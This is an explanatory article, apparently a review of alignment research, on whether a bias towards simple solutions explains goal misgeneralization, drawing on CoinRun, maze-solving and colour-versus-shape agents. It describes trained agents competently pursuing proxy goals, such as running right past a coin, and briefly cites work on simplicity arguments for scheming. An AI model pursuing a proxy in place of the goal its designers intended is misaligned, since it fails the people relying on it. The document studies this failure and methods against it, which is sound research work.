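# Simplicity bias as an explanation of goal misgeneralization

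## The argument that training favours simple goals

An agent learns to run and jump through the levels of a video game, earning reward only for reaching a coin that is always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually runs past it and continues to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

AI alignment researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The intended goal, here reaching the coin, is the one the designers reward during training. A proxy goal, here reaching the end of the level, is a different goal that earns high reward in training because it goes together with the intended goal there. Some researchers explain the failure by simplicity bias. They argue that training favours simple solutions and that the proxy goal is simpler than the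 intended one.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

The coin experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which also formally defines goal misgeneralization. The definition applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. It requires that the agent get low reward and behave in a goal-directed way in out-of-distribution situations, meaning kinds of situations that did not occur in training. To make "goal-directed" exact, the definition compares two families of hypotheses about a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. One family treats the agent as optimizing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a "device" d, a fixed rule with no aim.

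p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the weight an observer gives each hypothesis beforehand. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agent exceeds p_device on average, and Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward function the agent might be optimizing. Because the inference starts from η, an observer who gives simple reward functions more weight will tend to infer simple goals from ambiguous behaviour. Tests in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour are more reliable evidence of what an agent has learned.

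*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offered a broader definition that covers any learning system. It also requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it perform that task well. Suppose an agent runs past the coin because its network cannot recognize a coin away from the wall. This is goal misgeneralization under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, provided the agent is heading purposefully somewhere else. It is a failure of capability under the broader definition, unless brief retraining would send the agent to the coin.

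The broader definition also does not assume that the model represents a goal internally. It requires only that an observer can view the model's behaviour as solving some task well. This matters for claims about simple goals because the network may contain no explicit goal whose length could be measured. Researchers can instead compare the complexity of the policies (rules that map situations to actions) that serve each goal, or of the features those policies use.

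### Simplicity bias in classifiers

Training data alone never determine how a network will behave on new inputs, because more than one solution can fit them. Whatever leads a learning method to favour one of these solutions is called its inductive bias. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards simpler solutions. Much of the work on it concerns features, which are properties of the input that a network can use, such as an object's colour, shape or position. When applied to features, simplicity bias is the tendency to rely on the simplest one that predicts well.

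The best-known demonstration is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), whose first author is Harshay Shah. Readers easily confuse it with the 2022 paper that gave the definition above, which is on a different subject and whose first author is Rohin Shah.

Harshay Shah's group built artificial datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. Each example is a list of numbers, 50 by default, and the network must sort examples into two classes. In one dataset, the first number is a "linear" feature, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut separates them. The other 49 are "slab" features, along which the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. The group defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision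 boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature alone. Every feature in this dataset predicts the class perfectly, so a network could use any or all of them.

To find out which features a trained network used, the group replaced the linear feature's values with random ones that carried no information about the class, then separately did the same to all the slab features. They scored the network by AUC, a measure of how well its outputs separate the classes, on which 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUC fell to 0.5 when the linear feature was randomized, but stayed at 1.0 when all the slab features were. The result was the same with 249 slab features and a single linear one. The slab features were not too hard to learn, since networks reached 100% accuracy on them from the same number of examples after the group deleted the linear feature from the data.

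In a variant of the experiment, the group added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted the class only 95% of the time, while each slab feature still predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and ended with about 95% accuracy. They favoured the simpler feature even though it was less accurate, but explaining the coin-runner requires only a preference for the simpler of two equally good solutions.

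The group found the same pattern in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied only on the digits, though one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicles were the only cue. The group conjectured that the effect holds widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later proved a version for a broader class of data and found similar behaviour on real photographs. They also noted that "feature" has no rigorous general definition, which is one reason the early demonstrations used constructed datasets.

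### How far the effect extends

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made simplicity bias look more conditional. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, traced it largely to ReLU, a common activation function (the operation each artificial neuron applies to its input). They trained replacement activation functions on more than 20 datasets. The replacements brought almost no benefit for ordinary image classification. On several other kinds of task, networks that used them learned more complex functions and were more accurate. When a dataset contained a shortcut, networks with different activation functions learned different image features.

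The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, also matters. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks learn simpler mappings faster in most settings, but that one image network trained with the optimizer Adam learned them more slowly. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimizer. Networks trained with SGD learn features one after another, strongest first, whereas those trained with Muon learn them together. Each image in their data showed a handwritten digit and one lit pixel whose position also identified the digit. Trained on the same data, the SGD network relied more on the digit's shape and the Muon network relied more on the pixel.

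That result is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of simplicity bias. A rule about the position of one pixel is surely shorter to write down than a rule about handwriting, yet SGD, the optimizer with the stronger simplicity bias, favoured the handwriting. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD favoured the pixel instead and lost its advantage. Brightness changes the feature's salience, meaning how readily a given network learns it, without changing the length of the rule. A feature's salience need not match how simple it is to describe.

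*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a partial exception even on the original picture dataset, where it found networks that do attend to the vehicles. The evidence on large models is thin. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) noted that most studies use small models or controlled tasks, and found that an existing measure of the bias gave no consistent trend on CLIP, a family of large models that link images to text. Using a new measure based on sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, they found that a stronger bias often went with better out-of-distribution accuracy. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm generalization, depending on whether the simplest available solution is the one the designers intended.

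### From simple features to simple goals

The argument about goals takes this finding and applies it to agents. It runs in four steps:

1. Several goals fit the training data.
2. A proxy goal is simpler than the intended goal.
3. Training favours the simpler of the solutions that fit.
4. So the agent learns the proxy goal.

The least disputed step is that several goals fit the training data. This is a case of underspecification, in which several solutions fit the training data but behave differently in new situations. Rohin Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's parameters that both score well in training but behave differently in testing; which one results depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting values. The proxy goal need not fit the data perfectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy that pursues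 the proxy goal can still come close to the best average reward when distinguishing levels, the training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour, are rare enough.

The claim that the proxy goal is simpler needs evidence in each case. Langosco and colleagues expected proxy goals to be easier to learn, and gave different possible reasons: a proxy may use simpler features, it may use features that the model's inductive biases favour for some other reason, or it may be denser, so that the agent achieves it more often during training. Only the first of these is simplicity, so showing that an agent found a proxy goal easier to learn does not show that simplicity was the reason.

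The claim that training favours the simpler solution carries over from classifiers to agents only by analogy. A classifier receives a fixed set of labelled examples and a correction on each. A reinforcement learner gathers its own data by acting, so what it learns early changes what it later sees, and reward may arrive only after a long run of actions. Goals also differ in kind from features. Pursuing either "reach the coin" or "go right" requires a whole policy for jumping gaps and dodging enemies, and the two goals share most of that policy. The classifier experiments make a bias towards simple goals plausible, but they did not test for one.

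### Parameter volume and the order of learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, StefanHex and Julian_R (2022) proposed a mechanism that would apply to goals directly. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each possible setting of these parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A simple goal, they suggested, fixes few parameters and leaves the rest free. In a space of three dimensions, fixing one parameter leaves a surface, while fixing two leaves a line. A search that moves through the space until it finds a setting that works should hit the surface more often than the line.

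Suppose, for illustration, that one goal requires each of 10 parameters to lie within a particular tenth of its range, and another goal requires this of 13 parameters. The first goal occupies 10⁻¹⁰ of the parameter space and the second 10⁻¹³, so the first fills 1,000 times the volume. Each further parameter that a goal constrains divides its volume by ten. If training picked at random among the settings that work, even a small difference in complexity would make the simpler goal far more likely.

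The argument's weak point is its assumption that training reaches regions in proportion to their size. Training follows a path from a particular starting point, and nothing guarantees this result. The post presents the idea as a guess and includes no experiments, though it suggests some, such as training a few hundred networks and seeing how the solutions are distributed. It also acknowledges that parameters encode policies, so the argument needs the further assumption that simple goals have simple policies. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Simplicity arguments for scheming* discusses a different argument for the same preference: a solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more free for other work that earns reward.

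A commenter on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* replied that it may be better to think about "kinetics rather than energetics". In chemistry, energetics determines which product is most stable, and kinetics determines which forms fastest. By analogy, the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than the volume each solution fills. Suppose the agent discovers early in training that moving right brings reward. Most episodes then succeed, so looking for the coin would add little reward, and training exerts little pressure to learn it. The agent therefore keeps the goal it found first, regardless of how much volume each solution fills.

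Later evidence supports this reply. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in successive stages, and then let them choose between pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent's existing preference for it hindered learning a preference for the new feature, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences substantially. An argument from volume alone does not account for these effects of earlier training. The comparison of optimizers by Dragutinović and colleagues raises a similar problem, since SGD and Muon led to different dominant features with the same parameter space and data.

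Simplicity could still be part of the explanation, because simple things may also be the quickest to learn. But one would have to measure how quickly a learner picks up a solution rather than the size of the final solution.

### The circularity objection

A deeper objection is that what counts as "simpler" depends on a choice of code. The usual formal measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write down a rule in the chosen code. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any preference can be recast as a preference for simplicity. If a learner arrives at each solution with some probability p, there is a code that describes each one in about log₂(1/p) bits, so the most likely solutions have the shortest descriptions.

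Suppose that out of eight training runs, seven produce agents that run right and one produces an agent that seeks the coin. A code based on these frequencies, rounded up to whole bits, gives "run right" one bit and "seek the coin" three. If the results had been reversed, the same method would have made coin-seeking the simpler goal. Simplicity assigned this way can't explain the results, because it would fit any outcome. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that simplicity looks like a "catch-all term" for any preference. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith uses "trivial simplicity" for the sense in which simpler hypotheses are more likely by definition.

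Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, make a related criticism of attempts to explain why neural networks generalize well. Older statistical theory had theorems linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to reliable learning. The newer accounts call some property of a single model "simplicity" and rely on that familiar name instead of a theorem. Many properties could be given the name, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions of simplicity in current use that are not equivalent.

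The way out is to fix a measure of simplicity before training, without looking at which solution the learner ends up with. Harshay Shah's group did this by counting straight pieces, and their experiment could have come out against them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, did it for features that resist such counting. Their classifiers judged whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, while the digit's colour offered an unreliable clue. To measure one feature, the researchers trained a network on data in which they had shuffled all the others, and added up the excess error it made before it had learned the feature. The total, in bits, is an estimate of the feature's description length. They then predicted which feature a network would use after N training examples by looking for the lowest total cost:

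total cost = description length + N × (excess bits per example)

Suppose colour takes 100 bits to describe but adds 0.2 bits for every example because it sometimes misleads, while the digit's shape takes 1,100 bits and adds nothing. Colour gives the shorter total description up to 5,000 examples, and shape does beyond that. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data sometimes led the networks away from the intended feature. In one set-up, a complicated watermark predicted the label better than the digit did, and the networks eventually moved away from the digit as the data increased. Until then, the preference for simplicity had kept them on the intended solution.

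If the formula held for agents and a proxy goal fit every training level as well as the intended goal, neither goal would waste more bits than the other, and more training of the same kind would not make the agent switch between them. Levels where the two goals called for different behaviour would make the proxy goal waste more bits, and the number of these levels needed for a switch would grow with the gap in description length. However, Marty and colleagues count a feature as simple if the learner in question can acquire it from few examples, which brings simplicity close to salience and makes it relative to the network. A goal that is simple for one agent could therefore be complex for another, and its simplicity for either need not match how short it sounds in English.

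## CoinRun: an agent that runs right instead of to the coin

The experiment with the moved coin uses CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels automatically. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles, seeing only the pixels on the screen. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and no reward for anything else. In the training levels, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels where the coin lay in a random place the agent could reach.

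The large number of training levels helps explain why the agents stayed competent even as they ran past the coin. Agents that train on only a few levels tend to memorize sequences of moves, which fail when the level changes. These agents had learned skills that worked on new levels, and went wrong only in where they were heading.

The agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor chooses the next action based on the screen, and the critic uses the same screen to estimate how much reward the agent will go on to collect. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, PPO makes the actor more likely to choose it again in similar situations, while limiting how much one update can change the actor. The critic therefore influences what the actor learns, but it plays no part in choosing actions after training. In these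 agents, the actor and critic both used the output of a single shared network that processed the image.

### Simple actions or simple features

The researchers later weakened their explanation of the result. When they first presented it in 2021, they suggested that training favors the policy of running right because it is simple in terms of actions, since the agent just moves right as far as it can. They contrasted this kind of proxy with a simple feature of the input, such as the yellow coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues wrote only that running right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn". They gave simpler features as only one of the reasons a proxy goal might be easier to learn, and did not say which reason applied to CoinRun.

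Density, another proposed reason, is a poor explanation here. In training, an agent that reached the coin had also reached the end of the level, so the two goals succeeded equally often. The remaining explanations are simplicity or some other inductive bias, and how well simplicity explains the result depends on what is supposed to be simple.

An agent that runs right goes in the same direction whatever is on the screen, while an agent that seeks the coin has to find the coin and work out which way it lies. If simplicity is a property of the whole rule that maps the screen to a direction, running right is about as simple as a rule can be.

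The classifier experiments by Harshay Shah's group do not show that training favours rules that use no feature of the input, a claim that would need separate evidence. Their networks had to sort examples into two classes, and giving every example the same answer would have done no better than chance. Each network therefore had to use some feature, and the experiments showed which one it used.

A bias towards simple features might favour the coin, since a small yellow object is simple to detect and it marked the rewarded place in every training level. The coin may still have had low salience, because it covers few pixels and always appeared beside a large wall. But then salience would explain why the agent ignored the coin, despite the coin's simplicity. The 2021 hypothesis therefore needs a bias towards simple policies, which the evidence on features supports only by analogy.

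### How completely the agent ignores the coin

The classifiers in those experiments used only the simplest feature. If an equally strict bias produced the CoinRun result, the agents should behave as though the coin were invisible. They would still pick it up sometimes, because it often lies on their path. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so they seem to have had a slight tendency to go for it.

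Replications found less evidence of this tendency. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained agents with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. Averaged over ten training runs, the agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues followed the original training procedure and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that moved right and jumped at random. They thought the trained agent probably did better because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

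The invisible coin is the better comparison because it changes what the agent can see without changing how well it plays. The original study and the replication disagree on that comparison, and it is hard to say why because they used different algorithms and networks. If the slight tendency towards the coin is real, the agents learned a mixture of goals in which running right dominated, which a strict preference for the simplest goal would not produce.

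The replication also used about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as the original. The agents still learned to run to the end, because adding more levels of the same kind didn't favor any other behavior.

Moving the coin during training was much more effective. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization became much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further. Rohin Shah and colleagues instead varied how far from the end the coin could be. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level collected it wherever it appeared in testing.

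Moving the coin in only 2% of training levels removed most of the misgeneralization, which is surprising because an agent that ignores the coin loses so little reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels distinguish the proxy goal from the true one, some policy that pursues the proxy goal comes within α of the best possible average reward. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 and α = 0.02, an agent that runs right loses at most 0.2 points per level on average. In practice it loses less, because it hits some of the moved coins by accident. Training that stopped slightly short of the best score could therefore have left the agents running right.

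So a small loss of reward can largely overcome whatever bias favours running right. This is evidence of how strong the bias is, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the same pressure would overcome a preference for simple goals, for salient features, or for whatever the agent learned first.

### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Langosco and colleagues also examined the actor and the critic separately. They collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

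If the actor had learned the same goal as the critic, it would head for the wall and stay there. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through each time, although the critic gave its highest value estimates just before the wall. The actor's proxy goal was to move right, while the critic's was to reach the wall.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training ranks goals by simplicity and gives the agent the simplest one that fits. The actor and the critic learned from the same levels and rewards through a shared image network, so a single ranking should have given both the same goal. But the critic learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor learned to move right and did not stop there.

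A more promising explanation is that the actor and the critic have different jobs. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues gave them separate image networks and measured what information each extracted (*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Their tests included PPO agents on Procgen, the game collection that CoinRun is part of. Separating the networks increased information about the agent's actions by 23% in the actor's network and reduced it by 48% in the critic's. The critic's network specialized in predicting reward and representing how one moment leads to the next.

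In CoinRun, the actor can do well by moving right almost regardless of how far away the coin is. The critic's task depends on that distance because PPO discounts later rewards slightly. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a coin 10 steps away is worth about 9.9 points and one 500 steps away about 6.1. Estimating value well therefore requires some sign that the end is near, and the wall is a large and reliable one. The actor and critic in the CoinRun agents shared one image network, so the findings of Garcin and colleagues apply to them only indirectly, but the two tasks differ in the same way.

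The simplicity argument can be restated to cover two functions with different outputs. Moving right may be the simplest adequate rule for choosing actions, and closeness to the wall may be the simplest adequate basis for estimating reward. This version no longer includes the claim that the agent has a goal and that training produced this goal because it was simple.

The permeable wall also put the agent somewhere it had never been. During training, the episode ended at the coin, so neither component had been trained on anything beyond it. The actor had learned to move right in nearly every situation, and it kept doing so.

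*Bad Habits* (2023) describes "policy confounding", a rival explanation in which an agent's own behaviour creates correlations in the data it learns from. For example, an agent that always follows the same route can use a timer or its previous actions to choose what to do next as reliably as it can use a view of its surroundings. An agent that has started to run right in CoinRun mostly sees situations in which running right has worked so far, and it can succeed without checking where the coin is. The experimenters created the link between the coin and the end of the level, but the agent's behaviour could have strengthened its reliance on that link. The CoinRun experiments did not test this.

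### Counting the bits

If description length explains the results, it should also explain why a few randomly placed coins have such a large effect. The formula of Marty and colleagues adds the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits that the rule wastes on N examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "run right" takes 100 bits to describe and "go to the coin" takes 400, and count each level as one example. If the coin is always at the end, neither rule wastes any bits, so the totals stay at 100 and 400 however many levels the agent sees. This agrees with the replication, in which agents did not learn to seek the coin from 100 million levels.

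Now suppose that 2% of the levels are distinguishing levels and that "run right" wastes 5 bits on each of them. Its average waste is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 bits per level:

run right: 100 + N × 0.1 bits

go to the coin: 400 bits

The totals are equal at 3,000 levels, 60 of them distinguishing. With more levels, the coin rule has the lower total. The account thus explains how training can fully favor a simpler goal when the coin never moves, but favor the coin rule when the coin moves only occasionally.

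The formula fits the details less well. At 100,000 levels, "run right" would need 10,100 bits, compared with 400 for the coin rule. Agents should have finished switching well before the share of random coins reached 2%, yet Langosco and colleagues' agents kept improving as it rose above that. The true gap in description length could be much larger than 300 bits, or agents may switch more gradually than the formula implies. Marty and colleagues saw gradual changes even in their classifiers, which went through a stage of using both features.

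An experiment could test this account against an explanation based on lost reward alone. The formula depends on the total number of distinguishing levels, because each adds the same 5 bits, while the bound from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* depends on their share of all levels. An experimenter could keep 2,000 distinguishing levels and increase the number of ordinary ones from 98,000 to several million. The agent should still learn to seek the coin if the number matters, but should become more likely to run right if the share does. Varying the percentage of distinguishing levels in a training set of fixed size cannot separate the two explanations, because the number and the share rise together.

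The larger difficulty is that Marty and colleagues developed and tested their theory for supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets less reward, and it is not obvious how to convert reward into bits. It is also unclear what N should count, since an agent can play the same level more than once.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, developed a similar trade-off for reinforcement learning. They studied an idealized learner that assigns probabilities to policies and updates them after each episode. After n episodes, it favours policies for which the following sum is low:

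n × regret + λ × log n

Regret is the gap between a policy's average reward and the best possible average. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the policy's complexity. It is low, roughly, when many nearby settings of the network's parameters do almost as well. It therefore makes precise the idea that simple solutions fill more of the parameter space.

Suppose that running right has a λ one unit lower than seeking the coin. If the coin is always at the end, both policies have zero regret, and the learner's odds in favour of running right grow in proportion to the number of episodes, n. After 1,000 episodes they are roughly 1,000 times what they were after one. If the coin sometimes moves, running right has some regret. This lowers its log odds in proportion to n, while its lower λ raises them only in proportion to log n, so the learner eventually favours seeking the coin.

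Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on an agent that had to reach a piece of cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimate of λ rose.

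This experiment comes closest to measuring what the 2021 hypothesis assumed. The agent first learned to move in a fixed direction, a policy that was simpler by a measure that does not depend on which policy the agent ends up with. But the cheese moved in most episodes, so the agent could earn more reward by giving up the simple policy. The experiment did not show that a low λ decides the outcome when two policies earn equal reward, as they do in the original CoinRun training. It also did not provide values of λ for running right and seeking the coin in CoinRun.

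### Learning the coin without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues attributed goal misgeneralization to simplicity, writing that an AI "selects the simplest goal compatible with the data" and citing the classifier experiments by Harshay Shah's group in support. They did not measure how simple either goal was in CoinRun. They contributed a method for recovering the intended goal, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

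After ordinary training, the ACE agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving rewards, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. The algorithm compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin. A person could then choose between two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scored highly. With the coin function as its reward, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins.

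The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of the two candidates, without a human choosing between them, reached 65.42%. In one level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

The extra training was only 0.05% as long as the original 200 million steps, which is some evidence that the standard agent was capable of pursuing the intended goal, as the broader definition of goal misgeneralization requires. But the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it identifies the coin as a second candidate.

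The result does little to support the claim about simplicity. ACE looks for reward functions that match on the training levels but differ on new ones. This should help against any bias that makes an agent settle on one goal too early, whether it favours the simplest goal, the most salient one or the first one the agent found.

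## Maze agents: corner or cheese, colour or shape

Running right in CoinRun requires almost no information from the screen, so it is plausibly the simplest policy. Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the proxy goal has no such advantage. The agent, a mouse, had to find its way through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

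Going to the corner takes about as much path-finding as going to the cheese, because no fixed direction gets an agent through a maze. The two goals differ in how the agent identifies its destination, and it isn't obvious that the corner is easier to identify. The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, with padding around the smaller ones, so the corner was not always at the same place in the image. But the mouse started at the bottom left, so a general tendency to go up and right would have helped it early in training. Langosco and colleagues did not measure which destination was simpler.

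They did use a small grid to check that their definition counts this kind of behaviour as goal-directed. The formulas gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent with a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized its moves and got stuck when its starting point changed.

The preference for the corner was persistent. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer earned full reward. In a 5×5 region, for example, the corner is only one of up to 25 squares where the cheese might be.

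### Several goals in one network

Turner and colleagues (2023), in the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, examined an agent that had trained with the cheese in such a 5×5 region. They then tested it with the cheese anywhere in the maze, counting only mazes where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 69.1% of these mazes.

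Turner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agent's behaviour in 8,000 mazes, and it predicted the outcome in 2,000 others with 83.3% accuracy. The strongest predictor was how close the cheese was to the corner, and the agent was also more likely to go for the cheese if the path to it was short. The straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to matter too, even when the path length was the same, but the researchers reported in the post's discussion that it did not predict the outcome in some analyses of a second dataset.

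The team also found eleven channels halfway through the network that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of internal values laid out like a map of the maze. Setting a single value in one of these channels high often drew the mouse to the matching place in the maze, most reliably in the upper right. When the researchers subtracted the effect of seeing the cheese from the network's internal values, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. The paper version, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found something similar near the network's output, where many channels indicate which direction to take. These directions led to the cheese when it was inside the 5×5 region,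 but often led to the top right when it was outside.

All this concerns one network, which Turner and colleagues picked because they expected it to be interesting. Still, the work prompted a dispute about what inductive bias does. A commenter on the post criticized the idea that training first selects the highest-reward policies and inductive bias only breaks ties between them. If reward took priority, the commenter argued, training with the cheese in a 5×5 region should produce agents that always go to the cheese, since going to the corner often earns nothing. The network had instead learned several goals, some of which would not maximize reward on their own.

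Another commenter asked in reply whether anyone held the tie-breaking view. It would imply that training should nearly always produce a network that memorizes its data, and the commenter had never seen anyone predict that. But some published statements come close to this view, such as the claim by Armstrong and colleagues that an AI selects the simplest goal that fits the data.

The maze evidence is also weaker against tie-breaking than the original comment suggests. An agent that heads for the top right region and then goes to any nearby cheese will find the cheese in every training maze and earn about as much reward as one that always goes to the cheese, so inductive bias could still decide between the two. The evidence is a bigger problem for the idea that training settles on a single simple goal. "Go to the top right, then to the cheese if it is near" is a longer rule than "go to the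 cheese", at least in English. A network may still learn the longer rule more easily if paths to nearby cheese are easier to find than paths across a whole maze, but nobody in this dispute measured that.

### How often the cheese has to move

Distinguishing levels, here mazes with the cheese away from the corner, train the agent against following the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a similar maze with the corner at the top left and varied the share of these levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, the agents kept misgeneralizing until the share reached about 10%. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make the failure much rarer.

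The study also tested methods that choose training levels by regret, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible reward. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret on that maze, so the training program keeps the maze and uses it again. The agent therefore trains on a larger share of distinguishing levels than the underlying mixture contains. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mixture, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest method still prevented it at 0.001%. That method made edited copies of high-regret levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly.

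Like the moved coins in CoinRun, these methods increase the reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy. They do not make either goal simpler, so their success does not show what caused the bias towards the proxy.

Another maze experiment in the same study comes closer to identifying a cause. The cheese lay on a dish in most training levels, but the two were separated in the test. Reaching the cheese and reaching the dish are symmetrical tasks, so neither goal is simpler than the other. But the agent's input was a stack of grids, and the researchers could record the dish's position in several identical grids and the cheese's in only one. With one grid each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when levels that distinguished the two goals were rare. Adding copies of the dish grid made ordinary training significantly more likely to produce agents that followed the dish.

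The copies make the dish more salient, but they contain no new information and do not shorten the rule "go to the dish". A defender of simplicity could appeal to parameter volume instead. A network that receives six copies of the dish's position has more ways to track it, so solutions that follow the dish would fill more of the parameter space. This reply is coherent, but it makes a goal's simplicity depend on how many times the input repeats the relevant object, so someone who knew only the two goals could not have predicted which one the agent would favour.

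The dish maze also bears on whether the number of distinguishing levels matters or only their share. With the share held at 0.1%, agents trained the ordinary way gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps did not help enough. Because a lower share also means fewer steps in distinguishing levels, this doesn't establish that the share itself matters. At a share of 0.01%, 1,500 million steps would include roughly 150,000 in distinguishing levels, fewer than the 200,000 that an agent sees in 200 million steps at 0.1%. The result is therefore compatible with the description-length account, in which the number counts, but it also fits the simpler explanation that longer training brings the agent closer to the best possible reward.

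### A yellow line and a yellow gem

In the corner maze, the agent had to choose between a place and an object. Langosco and colleagues also tested a choice between colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether this is misgeneralization depends on what the designers wanted, since "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" both fit the training data perfectly.

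The result seems to fit the simplicity argument. The agent receives colour directly, as the values of single pixels, but it has to work out shape from the arrangement of many pixels. A bias towards simple features should therefore favour colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation. They first noticed that the comparison was uneven because the game shrinks each picture from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent sees it, which made line objects invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They then built a simpler maze with pure colours and objects that were equally visible. Training an agent in it took 40 minutes instead of about 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000.

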